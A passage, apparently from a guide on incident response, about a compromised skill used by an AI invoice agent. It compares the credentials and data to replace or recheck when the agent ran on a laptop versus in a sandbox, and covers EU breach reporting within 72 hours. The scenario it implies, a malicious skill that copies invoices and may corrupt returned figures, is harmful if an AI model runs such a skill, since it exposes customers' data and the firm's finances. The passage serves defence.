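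|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords, browser sessions and SSH keys on the laptop | Replace all of them | Out of reach |
| GitHub and ticket-system tokens | Replace both, and check every repository and ticket they open | The invoice agent never held them |
| Login for the AI provider | Replace it | Replace it, because the invoice agent uses it |
| Invoices the skill has read | Assume that the attacker has copies | Check the proxy's log for connections |
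| Figures the skill returned | Check all of them against the original invoices | The same |

The last row is the same in both columns because a sandbox can't ensure that a script's output is correct. If the skill read 300 invoices in two months, the finance team has to recheck them all, starting with the unpaid ones.

Customers and regulators may also have a right to know. Under EU data protection law, a firm must generally report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm will rarely know everything by then, but it can report what it has established and add the rest later. This is easier if the log records which invoices and tickets the agent opened.
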